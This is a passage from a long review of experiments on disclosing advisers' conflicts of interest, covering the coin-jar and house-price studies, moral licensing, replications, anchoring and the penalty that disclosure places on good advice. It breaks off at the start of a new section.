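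The results for advisers are also a little less secure than they look. Cain's tests estimate normal variation by pooling all the groups. Advisers with aligned pay mostly agreed with one another, while conflicted advisers varied widely in how much they inflated their advice, so pooling understates the uncertainty in a comparison between the two conflict groups. Calculated from only those two groups' averages and spreads, the p-value for the rise in advice is about .07 in both experiments. For the rise in inflation above the adviser's private estimate, which is the better measure of exaggeration, it is about .03 with the coins and just under .05 with the houses. Two experiments with effects in the same direction are more convincing than either alone, but results this close to the .05 threshold needed repeating.

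Feedback again made no significant difference, though there were only two rounds of it. Cain notes that real house buyers get even less, since few ever find out what the houses they turned down sold for. Estate agents see many sales, so if anyone learns from experience how to handle disclosures, it may well be the advisers.

### How realistic the experiments were

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, point to two features of the coin-jar experiment that may not carry over to financial advice. Receivers had no other way to earn money and almost no information besides the advice. A real investor who distrusts an adviser can invest less or leave, and the adviser then loses business. The student advisers also faced no penalty for bad advice, whereas a real adviser may face a complaint or a lawsuit. Both differences give real advisers more reason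 to look unbiased once the client knows about the conflict. The house-price experiment only partly addressed this objection. Its receivers had better information and a continuing relationship with the adviser, but they still could not leave or punish anyone.

Cain and Banker defend the original designs because, they argue, advisers could plausibly deny having lied. An adviser who knew only that a jar held between $10 and $30 could suggest $28 for one worth $20, and the receiver would have no proof of bad faith even after learning the true value. They think most real advice works this way. In some later experiments with results more favourable to disclosure, advisers had a much narrower range, and feedback could expose a suggestion outside it as a lie. A disclosure does more damage to an adviser whom the receiver has already caught lying.

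This is a good defence of the receivers' situation as realistic, but it does less to show that the advisers were realistic. The private estimates from the house-price experiment suggest that advisers there knowingly exaggerated by tens of thousands of dollars, and Cain and Banker concede that some of the original experiments involved intentional bias. The experiments are therefore better evidence about salespeople who know they are overselling than about doctors who believe their own biased advice.

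In their 2005 article, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore called the coin-jar task stylised and wrote that they did not believe disclosure always benefits advisers and harms receivers. Cain adds that two experiments cannot establish how disclosure usually performs, because nobody has sampled the full range of disclosures people meet in practice. According to a University of Chicago press release, *A study of house prices* (2010), the three still favoured transparency if people can understand what they read and nobody treats disclosure as a substitute for removing the conflict.

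### The replication

Sah (2019), in *Understanding the (perverse) effects of disclosing conflicts of interest*, repeated the house-price experiment. Advisers again recommended sale prices to people with less information, with and without disclosing a conflict. This part was a direct replication, but Sah slightly changed the receivers' side. She had worked with Cain and Loewenstein on other studies of disclosure, so she was not an outside sceptic, but her replication could still have contradicted the original finding.

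Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed the conflict. This is important support for the original result, which was close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Including the coin-jar work, three experiments have now found the effect, two of them with essentially the same task.

Sah found little or no support for the idea that disclosure led receivers to make higher estimates, make larger errors or discount advice more. She describes the original house-price study in the same terms. Her description agrees with Cain's dissertation on estimates but not on discounting, for which the dissertation reports a significant increase. That increase was also borderline, with a p-value of about .05 based on the two conflict groups' own spreads, so a modest change in the analysis could put it on either side of the significance threshold.

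An online atlas of replications lists Sah's study as the only recorded replication of the 2011 paper by Cain and colleagues and classes it as successful. That is a fair description of the result for advisers, but not for receivers. When Sah combined her data with the original study's in a meta-analysis, receivers were financially worse off with disclosure than without it. But the original study had already found such a loss, so the combined result depends partly on the finding being tested. Neither house-price study found evidence that disclosure left receivers better off.

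## Why advisers may give more biased advice after disclosing

In all three experiments, advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict, but this result alone does not show why. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore proposed two mechanisms. In strategic exaggeration, the adviser expects the receiver to discount his advice, so he exaggerates more to compensate. Cain compares disclosure to telling an audience to cover its ears, which may encourage advisers to "yell even louder". In moral licensing, the adviser feels freer to mislead the receiver because she has been warned.

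Which explanation is right matters when a client signs a disclosure form without reading it and her adviser knows this. She won't discount his advice because of the disclosure, so he has no strategic reason to exaggerate. But he may still feel that he has warned her and that the rest is up to her. If moral licensing occurs, unread disclosures could make advice worse without making clients more careful.

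In psychology, moral licensing usually has a slightly different meaning, which is that people behave less well after a good deed than they otherwise would have (Donnelly, 2024, *Moral Licensing*). Loewenstein and colleagues cite research on this effect, but they also suggest a simpler excuse, that a person who has received a disclosure should expect bias. This excuse fits the experiments better, because the experimenters decided which receivers would learn of a conflict, so the coin-jar and house-price advisers did little to earn moral credit. Donnelly describes a project to replicate the good-deed studies, carried out by 22 students in a Berkeley seminar that Moore co-taught. Even if the good-deed effect turned out to be weak, advisers might still think it acceptable to give biased advice to a client who has been warned.

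### What holds an adviser back before disclosure

Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge a logical problem with strategic exaggeration. An adviser who can earn more by exaggerating more, and has no scruples about it, should already be exaggerating as much as he can, so he could not exaggerate further after disclosure. If he does exaggerate more, something must have held him back before, and the effect of disclosure depends on what that was.

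An appraiser may value a $2,400 antique at $3,000 because he wants the client to overestimate its value by $600. If he expects her to take $400 off whatever he says after he discloses his conflict of interest, he has to exaggerate by $1,000 to get the same result, which is a simple form of strategic exaggeration.

He may instead have stopped because lying bothers him. Suppose he gains one unit for every dollar he adds to the client's estimate, and lying by x dollars costs him cx²/2 units of discomfort, so that large lies feel disproportionately worse. If the client's estimate rises by k dollars for each dollar he adds, his net gain is

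kx − cx²/2

The adviser does best by exaggerating by x = k/c, which is $600 when k = 1 and c = 1/600. If disclosure makes the client count only two-thirds of what he adds, each dollar of exaggeration gains him less, so he cuts it to $400. If the client instead subtracts a flat $400, he doesn't change his advice, because each extra dollar of exaggeration still gains him as much as before. Disclosure makes him exaggerate more only if it makes lying bother him less.

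The table shows how much each kind of appraiser would exaggerate after disclosure.

| Why he stopped at $600 | Client takes off a flat $400 | Client counts two-thirds of what he adds | Lying bothers him half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants her to be $600 too high | $1,000 | $900 | $600 |
| Lying bothers him | $600 | $400 | $1,200 |

Both mechanisms can affect the same adviser. If the client counts only two-thirds of the amount the second appraiser adds, but lying also bothers the appraiser half as much, the appraiser exaggerates by $800. Moral licensing can therefore increase bias even when the client's suspicion makes lying less worthwhile.

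A third kind of appraiser has no scruples but worries that the client will ignore a figure that looks absurd. He names the highest figure she will believe. Disclosure probably lowers that figure, so he should exaggerate less, which is roughly what supporters of disclosure hope for.

The original experiments gave advisers some reason to aim for a particular overestimate, since their pay stopped rising once the receiver's estimate was about $5 too high for a jar or $50,000 too high for a house. But without disclosure, the average adviser inflated his advice by only $3.32 for a jar or $31,351 for a house above his private estimate. If that estimate was right, he would not have earned the maximum even if the receiver had fully accepted his advice. So the limit on pay does not explain why most advisers held back. They may have had more modest targets, worried about credibility, or disliked lying.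 If they disliked lying, moral licensing explains the increase in bias after disclosure more easily than strategy does.

An adviser with a target need not be selfish. Loewenstein and colleagues imagine a doctor who "plays up" a new drug because he expects the patient to discount his advice. If the doctor sincerely believes that the patient should take the drug, his target matches his honest opinion, and he would exaggerate after disclosure for what he considers the patient's own good.

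### Testing the two mechanisms directly

An experimenter could separate the mechanisms by measuring how much advisers expect receivers to discount their advice. If advisers expect no discounting but still exaggerate more after disclosure, a strategic response to discounting is a poor explanation. The experimenter could also make receivers suspicious without disclosure, which would give advisers a discount to offset but no warning to use as an excuse. A more direct method is to ask people whether disclosure makes misleading advice more acceptable.

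Cain and colleagues examined each mechanism separately in the first two studies of their 2011 paper, before the house-price experiment. Study 1 dealt with strategic exaggeration. Loewenstein and colleagues report that many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased. A smaller group showed what they call "strategic restraint", making their advice less biased because they expected a warned receiver to discount advice that was too obviously exaggerated.

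Study 1 gives good reason to think that advisers consider how receivers will react, but not that this usually makes them exaggerate. Advisers who became more biased might have been offsetting the discount they expected receivers to apply, but moral licensing would also have made them more biased. Moral licensing cannot explain why other advisers became less biased, so their behavior is clearer evidence that advisers consider receivers' reactions.

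Study 2 found stronger support for moral licensing. Participants judged it less unethical to give biased advice intended to mislead someone if a disclosure came first. Ismayilov (2015), in *Essays on Promises, Trust and Disclosure*, reports that the average rating of how unethical this was fell from 5.4 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale, a large drop that took it slightly below the midpoint. But people who rate such advice as less unethical may still be reluctant to give it.

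It is also unclear how readily advisers think strategically. In *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, Ballyk (2025) studied advisers whose interests matched the receiver's, but whom the receiver had reason to distrust. The receiver started with option 1, and the adviser knew whether option 1, 2 or 3 was best for her. Some receivers' advice came from a computer that always recommended option 3, so most receivers would accept a recommendation of option 2 but reject one of option 3. When option 3 was best, a strategic adviser would therefore recommend option 2, because the receiver would probably reject option 3.

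In the first round, only 21% of Ballyk's advisers used this strategy, while 63% recommended whatever was best. After each round they learned how the receiver would have responded to each recommendation, yet only 45% used the strategy by round 20. When Ballyk let them choose separate recommendations for receivers who would reject option 3, 78% chose correctly. Asking advisers to predict what most receivers would do raised the share who used the best strategy by at least a third in every round.

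These advisers had no conflict of interest, and their best strategy was to hold back, so the experiment does not test strategic exaggeration. But it suggests that many people ignore the receiver's likely reaction until something draws their attention to it. Disclosure might do this, because an adviser who has to write that they are "paid based on how high" the estimate is is likely to wonder how the receiver will react.

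### Experiments that found no increase in bias

Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, measured the expectations that strategic exaggeration depends on. Their participants were 170 students at Tilburg University, half of them advisers and half receivers. An adviser saw how much each of two options would pay him and the receiver, then told her that one of them would earn her more. She chose without seeing her own payoffs. When the conflict was small, one option paid the adviser €8 and the receiver €3, and the other paid them €6 each. When it was large, one option paid the adviser €15 and the receiver €5, and the other paid the reverse.

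With disclosure, the receiver also saw how much each option paid the adviser. Eighteen pairs played without disclosure and 31 with it. In another 36 pairs, the receiver decided whether to see the adviser's payoffs, and the adviser learned of that decision before giving advice. Everyone played twice, with different partners, and got no feedback until the end. Advisers also earned a bonus for correctly guessing whether the receiver would follow each possible message.

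With these guesses, the experimenters could calculate how much each adviser expected to gain by lying. An adviser lies if

(p₁ − p₂) × G ≥ c

Here p₁ is the chance that the receiver picks the adviser's preferred option if he recommends it, and p₂ is the chance that she picks it if he recommends the other one. G is how much more he earns if she picks his preferred option, and c is the moral cost of lying. If he puts the chances at 80% and 30% and stands to gain €10, he expects to earn €5 more by lying.

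Disclosure could raise or lower this expected gain. A receiver who knows what the adviser wants may be less willing to follow a recommendation for it, which lowers p₁. But advice against the adviser's own interest becomes more convincing, which lowers p₂ too, so an honest adviser gives up more. If p₁ falls from 75% to 55% and p₂ from 25% to 0%, the gap between them widens from 50 to 55 percentage points, and lying becomes slightly more worthwhile. Ismayilov argues that the clearest evidence for moral licensing would be an increase in lying despite a fall in the expected gain.

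Disclosure raised the rate of lying by 9% with the small conflict and by 2% with the large one, but both differences could easily be due to chance (p = .56 and .86). Advisers expected receivers to react very little to the disclosure. After the experimenters allowed for the expected gain, the estimated effect of disclosure on lying was almost exactly zero. Advisers were also no more likely to lie to receivers who had asked to see the advisers' payoffs, although the experimenters had thought that this sign of mistrust might strengthen the moral licence.

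However, the estimate has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the data are compatible with an effect of up to about 18 points in either direction. Before allowing for the expected gain, the experimenters had nearly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in lying from 44% to 66%, but they could easily have missed a smaller one. The journal article's abstract concludes that advisers "do not find deceiving morally more acceptable" with disclosure, but the data justify only the thesis version's more cautious report of no support for moral licensing.

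The advisers' guesses are also an unreliable way to tell strategic motives from moral ones. On average, they expected to lose €0.65 by lying without disclosure and to gain €0.06 with it, so the average adviser thought his message would hardly affect whether the receiver picked his preferred option. Yet without disclosure, 56% lied when the conflict was large, and roughly three-quarters of receivers would have followed the advice. Either many advisers did not base their messages on their expectations, or the guesses measured those expectations badly.

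The design may also have weakened both mechanisms. An adviser could lie or tell the truth, but he could not tell a bigger lie to make up for the receiver discounting his advice. With disclosure, the receiver learned which option the adviser preferred, but not whether that option was bad for her. This was a weaker warning than receivers got in the house-price experiment, so it may have given advisers less of an excuse to lie.

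Chen and Richardson's *Conflict of Interest, Disclosure, and Vertical Relationships* (2016) used a task closer to selling investments. An informed adviser recommended one of two assets to a client and suggested a price to offer for it. Advisers with a conflict were paid extra for selling one of the assets. Clients who received a disclosure learned that this payment existed but not its size.

In *Conflict of Interest, Disclosure and Vertical Relationships*, Chen and Richardson (2019) report that a conflict of interest led advisers to more often recommend the asset that was worse for the client. Disclosing the conflict changed neither the advisers' recommendations nor how often clients rejected them. Clients still earned more with disclosure, and advisers were worse off, which is the opposite of the pattern in the coin-jar and house-price experiments. Chen and Richardson found no sign of strategic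 exaggeration or moral licensing.

It is unclear how clients gained if neither the recommendations nor the rejections changed. Advisers suggested a price as well as an asset, so clients may have gained from better prices. Small differences in recommendations and rejections might also have added up. With 26 advisers in one conflict group and 28 in the other, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in recommendations. Still, its result is hard to reconcile with the view that disclosure generally harms people who receive advice.

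Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* supports the original finding. It also used coin jars, but in a market where advisers had reputations to protect, and it concludes that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse. The increase in bias seems real in tasks where advisers can inflate a number, but there is little sign of it in the two experiments where they chose between two options.

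### Professional norms

Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, suggests that disclosure might have opposite effects in different settings because it reminds advisers of the norm, meaning what people think advisers in that setting are expected to do. Disclosing a conflict therefore leads advisers to give less biased advice where the norm is to put clients first, but more biased advice where they are expected to look after themselves.

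Sah tested this in a series of studies with money at stake. Disclosure tended to increase bias when participants with no professional training played financial advisers, but to reduce it when they played medical advisers. Sah also found that disclosure typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers, whose own norms often emphasise putting clients first.

The results for professionals matter for policy because the students in the house-price experiment had a financial incentive but no professional code. If Sah is right, their behaviour may be a poor guide even to financial advisers, let alone doctors. But professionals may not all respond like the average one. For example, a broker whose office rewards the highest sellers may have learned a different norm from the one in his training manual.

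In the model of the appraiser, Sah's account concerns c, how much lying bothers him. Moral licensing lowers c, while a reminder of duty raises it. The two ideas are therefore compatible, and advisers may feel free to mislead a client they have warned only where people already tolerate some self-interest. This explanation risks circularity, because one could explain any result by choosing the norm afterwards. Sah's contrast between medicine and finance is more convincing, since most people would have predicted, before seeing the results, which setting puts clients first.

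### Were the lies too obvious?

Cain and Banker defend the original designs and also object that experiments favourable to disclosure make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. In Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt's experiment, feedback often exposed advisers who had named figures they knew to be impossible. Cain and Banker compare this to being warned that your doctor lies to you, rather than that your doctor might be biased. They make a similar complaint about Church and Kuang's experiment, where receivers who chose to impose sanctions could be sure that a lying adviser would be penalised, even if they hadn't noticed the lie.

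The objection to both designs is strong. Few patients can prove that their doctor lied, and no system automatically punishes a doctor whom a patient suspects of lying. These experiments combined disclosure with exposure or punishment, so the results do not establish that disclosure alone would restrain advisers.

The objection is only partly successful against Sah. Cain and Banker point out that in some of the studies, medical advisers knew that the option they might recommend was clearly worse for the patient, while financial advisers could plausibly deny giving bad advice. Deniability, rather than medical norms, might therefore explain the difference between the two groups. But they acknowledge that other studies removed deniability in both settings and that disclosure still reduced lying under medical norms, which largely answers the concern about deniability. They also argue that these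 studies concern deliberate lies, whereas much of the bias in medicine is unintentional. They do not discuss Sah's finding that disclosure typically reduced bias among professional advisers.

Cain and Banker do not discuss Ismayilov and Potters' experiment, and their objection applies less well to it. Advisers in that experiment knew when they were lying, but receivers couldn't tell and got no feedback until both rounds were over, so fear of exposure cannot explain why lying did not clearly increase. People may still need an ambiguous situation before they will use disclosure as an excuse. An adviser can tell himself he is being optimistic when he says that a house might be worth $250,000, but not when he says that the worse of two options pays more.

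The evidence for moral licensing has the same weakness. Cain and Banker mention that one of the 2011 studies asked advisers to rate how ethical it was to deliberately give advice outside a range known to contain the true number of jelly beans in a jar. Such advice is as clear a lie as any in the experiments they criticise. If deliberate lying is a poor model of a doctor's bias, then ratings of how ethical it is to lie are also weak evidence that disclosure makes doctors feel licensed to give biased advice.

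Strategic exaggeration may be the greater danger with doctors who sincerely believe their own biased advice. A doctor who is sure that the better-paid treatment is also the better one does not feel guilty of lying. If he expects the disclosure to put the patient off, he has a well-meaning reason to recommend the treatment more forcefully. Cain asks whether an adviser with only the client's interests at heart might do this, but the coin-jar and house-price experiments cannot show whether one would, because their advisers gave inflated figures that they did not believe.

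## Why receivers discount too little, too much or erratically

A receiver who discounts advice by the right amount is safe however much the adviser exaggerates. To do this, she has to notice the disclosure, recognise it as a reason for caution, estimate how far the conflict has shifted this adviser's advice, and correct her own judgment by that amount. People have trouble at every step, and some of their mistakes lead them to discount too little and others too much.

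### Noticing the disclosure

The coin-jar experimenters put the warning in bold type directly below the advice, but patients rarely get anything so obvious. Since 2014 a US government website, Open Payments, has listed what drug and device companies pay individual doctors. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) cites surveys in which fewer than 5% of adults knew about their own doctor's payments or had used the site. Stanford's *Two-thirds of patients see doctors who are paid by drug and device companies* reports that only 12% of patients knew the information was public, so the rest could hardly have used it to judge their doctors' advice.

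Disclosure ought to work better when it goes straight to an expert. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested this with reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, who assess papers before the editors decide whether to publish them. A paper's authors are in the adviser's position, and the reviewer must judge how far to believe them.

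The trial covered 1,480 papers and 838 reviewers between 2014 and 2018. Software randomly chose whether each paper's first reviewer would see the authors' conflict-of-interest statements, then alternated for later reviewers, so most papers had reviewers of both kinds. Reviewers did not know who the authors were, and editors did not know about the trial. Within a day of receiving the paper, each reviewer in the disclosure group got an email with the authors' exact statements or a note that they had declared no conflict.

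The main outcome was the reviewers' rating, from 1 to 5, of how desirable the paper was for publication. They also rated its originality or importance, the accuracy of its abstract, its methods, the support for its conclusions, its treatment of limitations, the clarity of its writing and its objectivity. The main analysis used the 888 papers with at least one review of each kind. The last column shows the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data.

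| Papers | Number | Rating with disclosure | Rating without | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 888 | 2.74 | 2.70 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| Conflict declared | 319 | 2.96 | 2.85 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| No conflict declared | 569 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| Commercial funding declared | 115 | 2.88 | 2.85 | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.30) |

The ratings in the second row show no sign that reviewers discounted papers with a declared conflict. They were slightly higher with disclosure, and the interval allows for an average drop of only about 0.05 points. The journal's editors had typically said it would take a difference of 0.4 to change their decision. Six of the seven other ratings were also slightly higher with disclosure. Only the one for the abstract had an interval that excluded zero, and one such result among eight ratings could easily occur by chance.

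### Why the reviewers' ratings did not change

Inattention explains only part of this. In a follow-up survey, 78% of reviewers in the disclosure group recalled seeing the information. Reviewers agreed more strongly that the authors had "significant conflicts of interest" when the authors had declared one, but their average agreement was still only 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.35 for the other papers. The typical reviewer seems to have read the statement and decided that the conflict was minor.

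That may often have been correct. The form asked about all grants, and of the trial's 525 papers with a declared conflict, 140 reported government money and only 115 commercial money. Discounting would make most sense for the commercially funded papers, but there were too few of them to rule out a drop of nearly a quarter of a point in their scores.

Reviewers may also not have known what to do about a conflict. John and colleagues point out that nobody tells reviewers whether a serious conflict calls for rejection, closer study of the methods or a second expert. Yet the reviewers mostly agreed that they knew what effect the information should have on their evaluation (3.93 out of 5), though they were less sure that a typical reviewer would know (3.19). When the survey asked what rating they would have given in the other group, the average answer was 2.67, against an actual average of 2.69,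 so by their own account they had made almost no correction for the conflict.

Another possibility is that the reviewers had already spotted any bias in the papers themselves. John and colleagues reply that papers with conflicts should then have scored lower even without disclosure, but they scored higher. This does not settle the matter, because well-funded studies may be better in other ways. A reviewer can also inspect a paper's methods and data, whereas an appraiser's client has only the appraiser's word, so a reviewer has less need to guess at bias from the funding. But earlier research found that industry-funded trials favour their sponsors even after allowing for study quality, which suggests that some bias gets past a careful reader. John and colleagues' trial had no independent measure of each paper's bias, so we cannot tell how much the reviewers should have lowered their scores.

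Earlier experiments mostly found that doctors consider research less credible when it comes with a conflict of interest. But these experiments typically asked doctors to rate several invented abstracts in a row, which draws attention to the funding. Real reviewers read one paper at a time, and in the one experiment where each doctor saw a single abstract, disclosure had no effect.

### Reading a conflict as a sign of expertise

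Some receivers notice a disclosure and trust the adviser more because of it. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports one field study and five experiments with blog posts. The disclosures were short, clear and conspicuous, but readers had plenty of other material to look at. Readers who saw a post with a disclosure trusted the blogger more than those who saw one without, and thought better of the recommendation and the company that had sponsored it.

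Readers apparently took the sponsorship as evidence that the blogger knew the subject. Cain imagines a doctor whose research is funded by the maker of the drug she prescribes. Her patient may likewise conclude that she is "deeply involved" and therefore knowledgeable.

A patient who learns that a company pays his doctor can reasonably infer that the doctor is an expert, because companies have reason to hire people who know their field. An expert's advice should contain less error, but a sponsored expert can still be wrong by a small and very consistent amount in the sponsor's favour. The patient discounts the advice too little if his new confidence in the doctor's knowledge makes him forget this bias.

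The effect of a disclosure depends heavily on how carefully people think about it. A reader focused on choosing a camera may notice the sponsorship without thinking much about it and take it as a sign that the adviser is an expert. When Sah and colleagues had readers deliberate on the disclosure, the inference of expertise and its persuasive effect both weakened. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) adds that, in that research, careful thought about a disclosure also lowered trust. Regulators usually ask for short, prominent notices, but on a busy page such a notice may get just enough attention to make the adviser look impressive.

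The effect is not universal even for sponsored posts. *Effects of Different Sponsorship Disclosure Message Types on Consumers’ Trust and Attitudes* reports an online experiment in which sponsorship disclosures reduced trust in product reviewers. Differences in how closely people read the notices could explain the conflicting results, but so could differences in the products, wording or reviewers.

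Disclosure might also raise trust by making an adviser look open. Cain cites research in which managers who disclosed bad news about future earnings gained credibility, at least in the short term. But admitting that profits will fall is different from admitting a motive to mislead. In one of Sah and Feiler's experiments, advisers introduced the conflict with "I would like you to know", as if they were disclosing it voluntarily. Half of their clients still wanted a different adviser next time, compared with 27% of clients who heard of no conflict.

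### Suspecting every doctor except one's own

A receiver who does see a conflict as a reason for caution still has to decide whether it affects her own adviser. Cain says patients tend to make an exception for their own doctor, relying on a 1998 survey of 196 patients at two American medical centres. *Knowledge, Beliefs and Attitudes of Patients and the General Public* (Fadlallah, Nas and colleagues, 2016) reports that 54% of these patients knew that drug companies give doctors gifts, and 27% thought their own doctor accepted them. Only 20% thought their doctor did not, and 53% were unsure.

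These figures are about whether doctors accept gifts, not whether gifts sway them, and most patients were uncertain rather than in denial. The figures support the claim that patients are slower to see a conflict in their own doctor than in the profession, which is weaker than Cain's claim.

There is better evidence that people generally trust their own doctors more than the medical profession. On a scale from 5 to 25, Kanter and colleagues found average trust of 20.5 in people's own doctors and 15.4 in the profession. They sampled only people who had kept the same doctor for two years, which presumably excluded some who had left a doctor they distrusted. Even so, patients cannot all be right to make an exception for their own doctor, since nearly every doctor has patients. If they all make that exception, a warning about doctors in general will not lead any of them to discount their own doctor's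 advice.

### Anchoring

Suppose the receiver gets past all this and decides that an appraisal of $3,000 is probably inflated. She still has to stop the figure from influencing her. Anchoring is the pull that a number already in mind exerts on a later estimate, and it works even with numbers that have nothing to do with the question. In one demonstration that Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the sum as a year, and said whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after it. Then they guessed the actual year. Those with higher phone numbers tended to guess later years. (The answer is 451.)

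People are vulnerable to anchoring because they seldom have a ready-made valuation in memory. They construct one when asked, from whatever is on their minds. Experience and incentives to be accurate offer little protection. Changing a house's listing price shifted the appraisals of professional estate agents, who are supposed to judge a house by its size, condition and location.

A number can also sway people who know that someone chose it to influence them. In a mock trial, jurors who heard the plaintiff ask for between $15 million and $50 million gave a median award of $15 million, while those who heard a request for between $50 million and $150 million gave a median award of $50 million. The judge had instructed the jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence.

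Cain and Moore tested whether a more explicit warning would help. They asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, and more accurate answers gave a better chance of winning one of three $100 prizes. Before answering, students said whether the true figure was above or below a suggested one, which was 50% too high or 50% too low. For the population, then 281 million, the suggestions were 422 million and 141 million.

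Each student also read one of four statements about where the suggestions came from. One attributed them to someone who wanted an "artificially high" answer, another to someone who wanted a low one, and a third to chance. In the last, which imitated brokerages' vague notices, the person "may have been trying" to push the answer one way or another.

Answers averaged about 0.35 standard deviations above the overall mean after high suggestions and about 0.35 below it after low ones. The statements did not significantly change the answers overall or the effect of the suggestions. Students who had read that someone was trying to manipulate them did not clearly resist the suggestions any better than students who had read that the numbers were random.

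The test could have missed a modest benefit, because with four statements and 112 students, only about 28 would have read each statement. Cain and Moore also paired every statement with both kinds of suggestion. A student might therefore read that someone wanted a high answer and then see a suggestion of 141 million, which she may have known was far too low. Students who noticed the mismatch had good reason to ignore the warning. Real disclosures seldom conflict so obviously with the advice.

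Any movement towards a random number is a mistake because the number contains no information, but an appraiser's figure usually contains some, so a sensible client should move part of the way towards it. Anchoring makes her likely to move too far. Since a higher figure is also a higher anchor, this helps explain why an appraiser can gain from exaggerating even after disclosure.

Anchoring cannot fully explain these errors, because it predicts that everyone will discount too little. In the coin-jar experiment, disclosure mainly made receivers less consistent. Cain suggests two reasons. Receivers who stop trusting the advice fall back on their own guesses, which vary widely because they are based on little information. Receivers also disagree about how selfish advisers are, so given the same figure and the same warning, one may subtract a dollar and another ten.

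### When good advice is marked down

Most experiments on disclosure use bad advice, so any loss of trust looks like a success. In six experiments with 1,766 participants, Sah and Feiler studied advisers who gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict.

In the first experiment, 374 people chose between two lotteries, Portfolio A, with prizes worth $17 on average, and Portfolio B, with prizes worth $13 on average. All the advisers recommended A. Those in the disclosure group added that they were required to reveal a $10 bonus they would earn if the client took this advice. Choosing A benefited both adviser and client, so their interests did not strictly conflict in the outcome, although the payment might have caused a conflict. Some clients could see every prize and check that A was better.

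With disclosure, 33% of clients wanted a different adviser for a future decision, compared with 14% without it. The loss of trust was no smaller among clients who could check the advice. Disclosure also cut the share who chose portfolio A from 93% to 85%. Those who switched to portfolio B gave up $4 in expected prizes, or about 32 cents per client across the whole group. Sah and Feiler had made no prediction about the choice of portfolio, and the result was only just significant (p = .04), so the evidence that disclosure leads people to reject good advice is weaker than the evidence that it makes them trust the adviser less.

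A second experiment measured the distrust in dollars. After receiving the same good advice, 164 students chose between a guaranteed sum and whatever share of $10 the adviser had decided to give them. On average, they would rely on the adviser once the guaranteed sum fell to $3.69 without disclosure, but only once it fell to $3.13 with disclosure.

Sah and Feiler call this loss of trust the disclosure penalty. They attribute it to clients wondering what sort of person gets into such a position, and blaming the adviser's character rather than the pay system. Choosing B with all the prizes in view doesn't make sense, but some of the distrust seems reasonable. An adviser with a $10 bonus for A might have recommended A even if it had been the worse choice, so his good advice is poor evidence of honesty. Next time the bonus might be on the wrong portfolio, so it makes sense to prefer an adviser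 with no known bonus.

In the next experiments, advisers earned a bonus for selling B, the worse portfolio, so disclosure also revealed when an adviser had given up money to recommend A. Sah and Feiler call this the altruistic signal. Among 541 participants, disclosure raised the share who wanted to change advisers from 32% to 56% when the adviser recommended B, but only from 19% to 20% when he recommended A. Sah and Feiler think admiration for the sacrifice and suspicion of the bonus cancelled out.

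They tested this by telling some clients that the adviser had no say in the bonus. Only 7% of these clients wanted to change advisers, compared with 18% who got the ordinary disclosure and 14% who got none. The difference between 7% and 14% was not significant, but these clients rated the adviser significantly more trustworthy than either of the other groups did. In the final experiment, participants imagined a doctor who advised against a scan for their daughter. They trusted him slightly more if he mentioned that his hospital, like most, was paid for each scan. When an adviser recommends against his own interest, then, how much disclosure counts against him depends partly on whether people think he chose to have the conflict.

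People can also discount research before it has been done. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) told people about a planned study of trans fats in food and varied who would carry it out. The possible partners were the food company Kellogg's, a university, a government agency and a campaigning group of scientists, in every combination. When Kellogg's was included, people expected a less fair process and were less willing to treat the research as a legitimate source of knowledge. This may be a reasonable first guess, given the record of industry-funded trials, but it becomes a mistake if good methods and full data cannot later change people's minds.

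### Accurate discounting

A disclosure protects receivers only if they discount more when the advice is more biased. Suppose half of all advisers are unbiased and the other half give figures that are 10 too high. The table compares several ways receivers might respond, assuming bias is the only source of error in the advice.

| What the receiver does | Taken off unbiased advice | Taken off biased advice | Average discount | Typical error |
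|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Takes the same moderate amount off all advice | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Assumes everyone is biased | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.1 |
| Takes off 0 or 10 at random | 0 or 10 | 0 or 10 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Mostly tells the advisers apart | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Mostly gets them the wrong way round | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8.0 |

The most suspicious receiver does no better than the most trusting one. Four of the six receivers discount by 5 on average, which is exactly the average bias, yet their typical errors run from 2 to 8. If B is the bias and D is the discount, the square of the typical error is

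(mean of B − mean of D)² + variance of B + variance of D − 2 × covariance of B and D

Discounting too little or too much on average increases the first term, and erratic discounting increases the variance of D. The covariance measures the extent to which larger discounts go with larger biases. If a receiver cannot tell advisers apart, the covariance is zero, and the best she can do is subtract the average bias from all the advice she gets.

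This is why a fall in trust after disclosure is weak evidence that the disclosure worked. Sah and Feiler likewise argue that lower trust benefits clients only when the advice is biased. Disclosure can help a client distinguish advisers who have a conflict from those who don't, which is useful if the first group gives more biased advice. It doesn't help the client distinguish an adviser who resisted the money from one who gave in, because both have to make the same statement. And if all brokers have conflicts, as SEC staff say, a notice that merely says a conflict exists doesn't help a client choose between them.

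## Why disclosure can make advice harder to refuse

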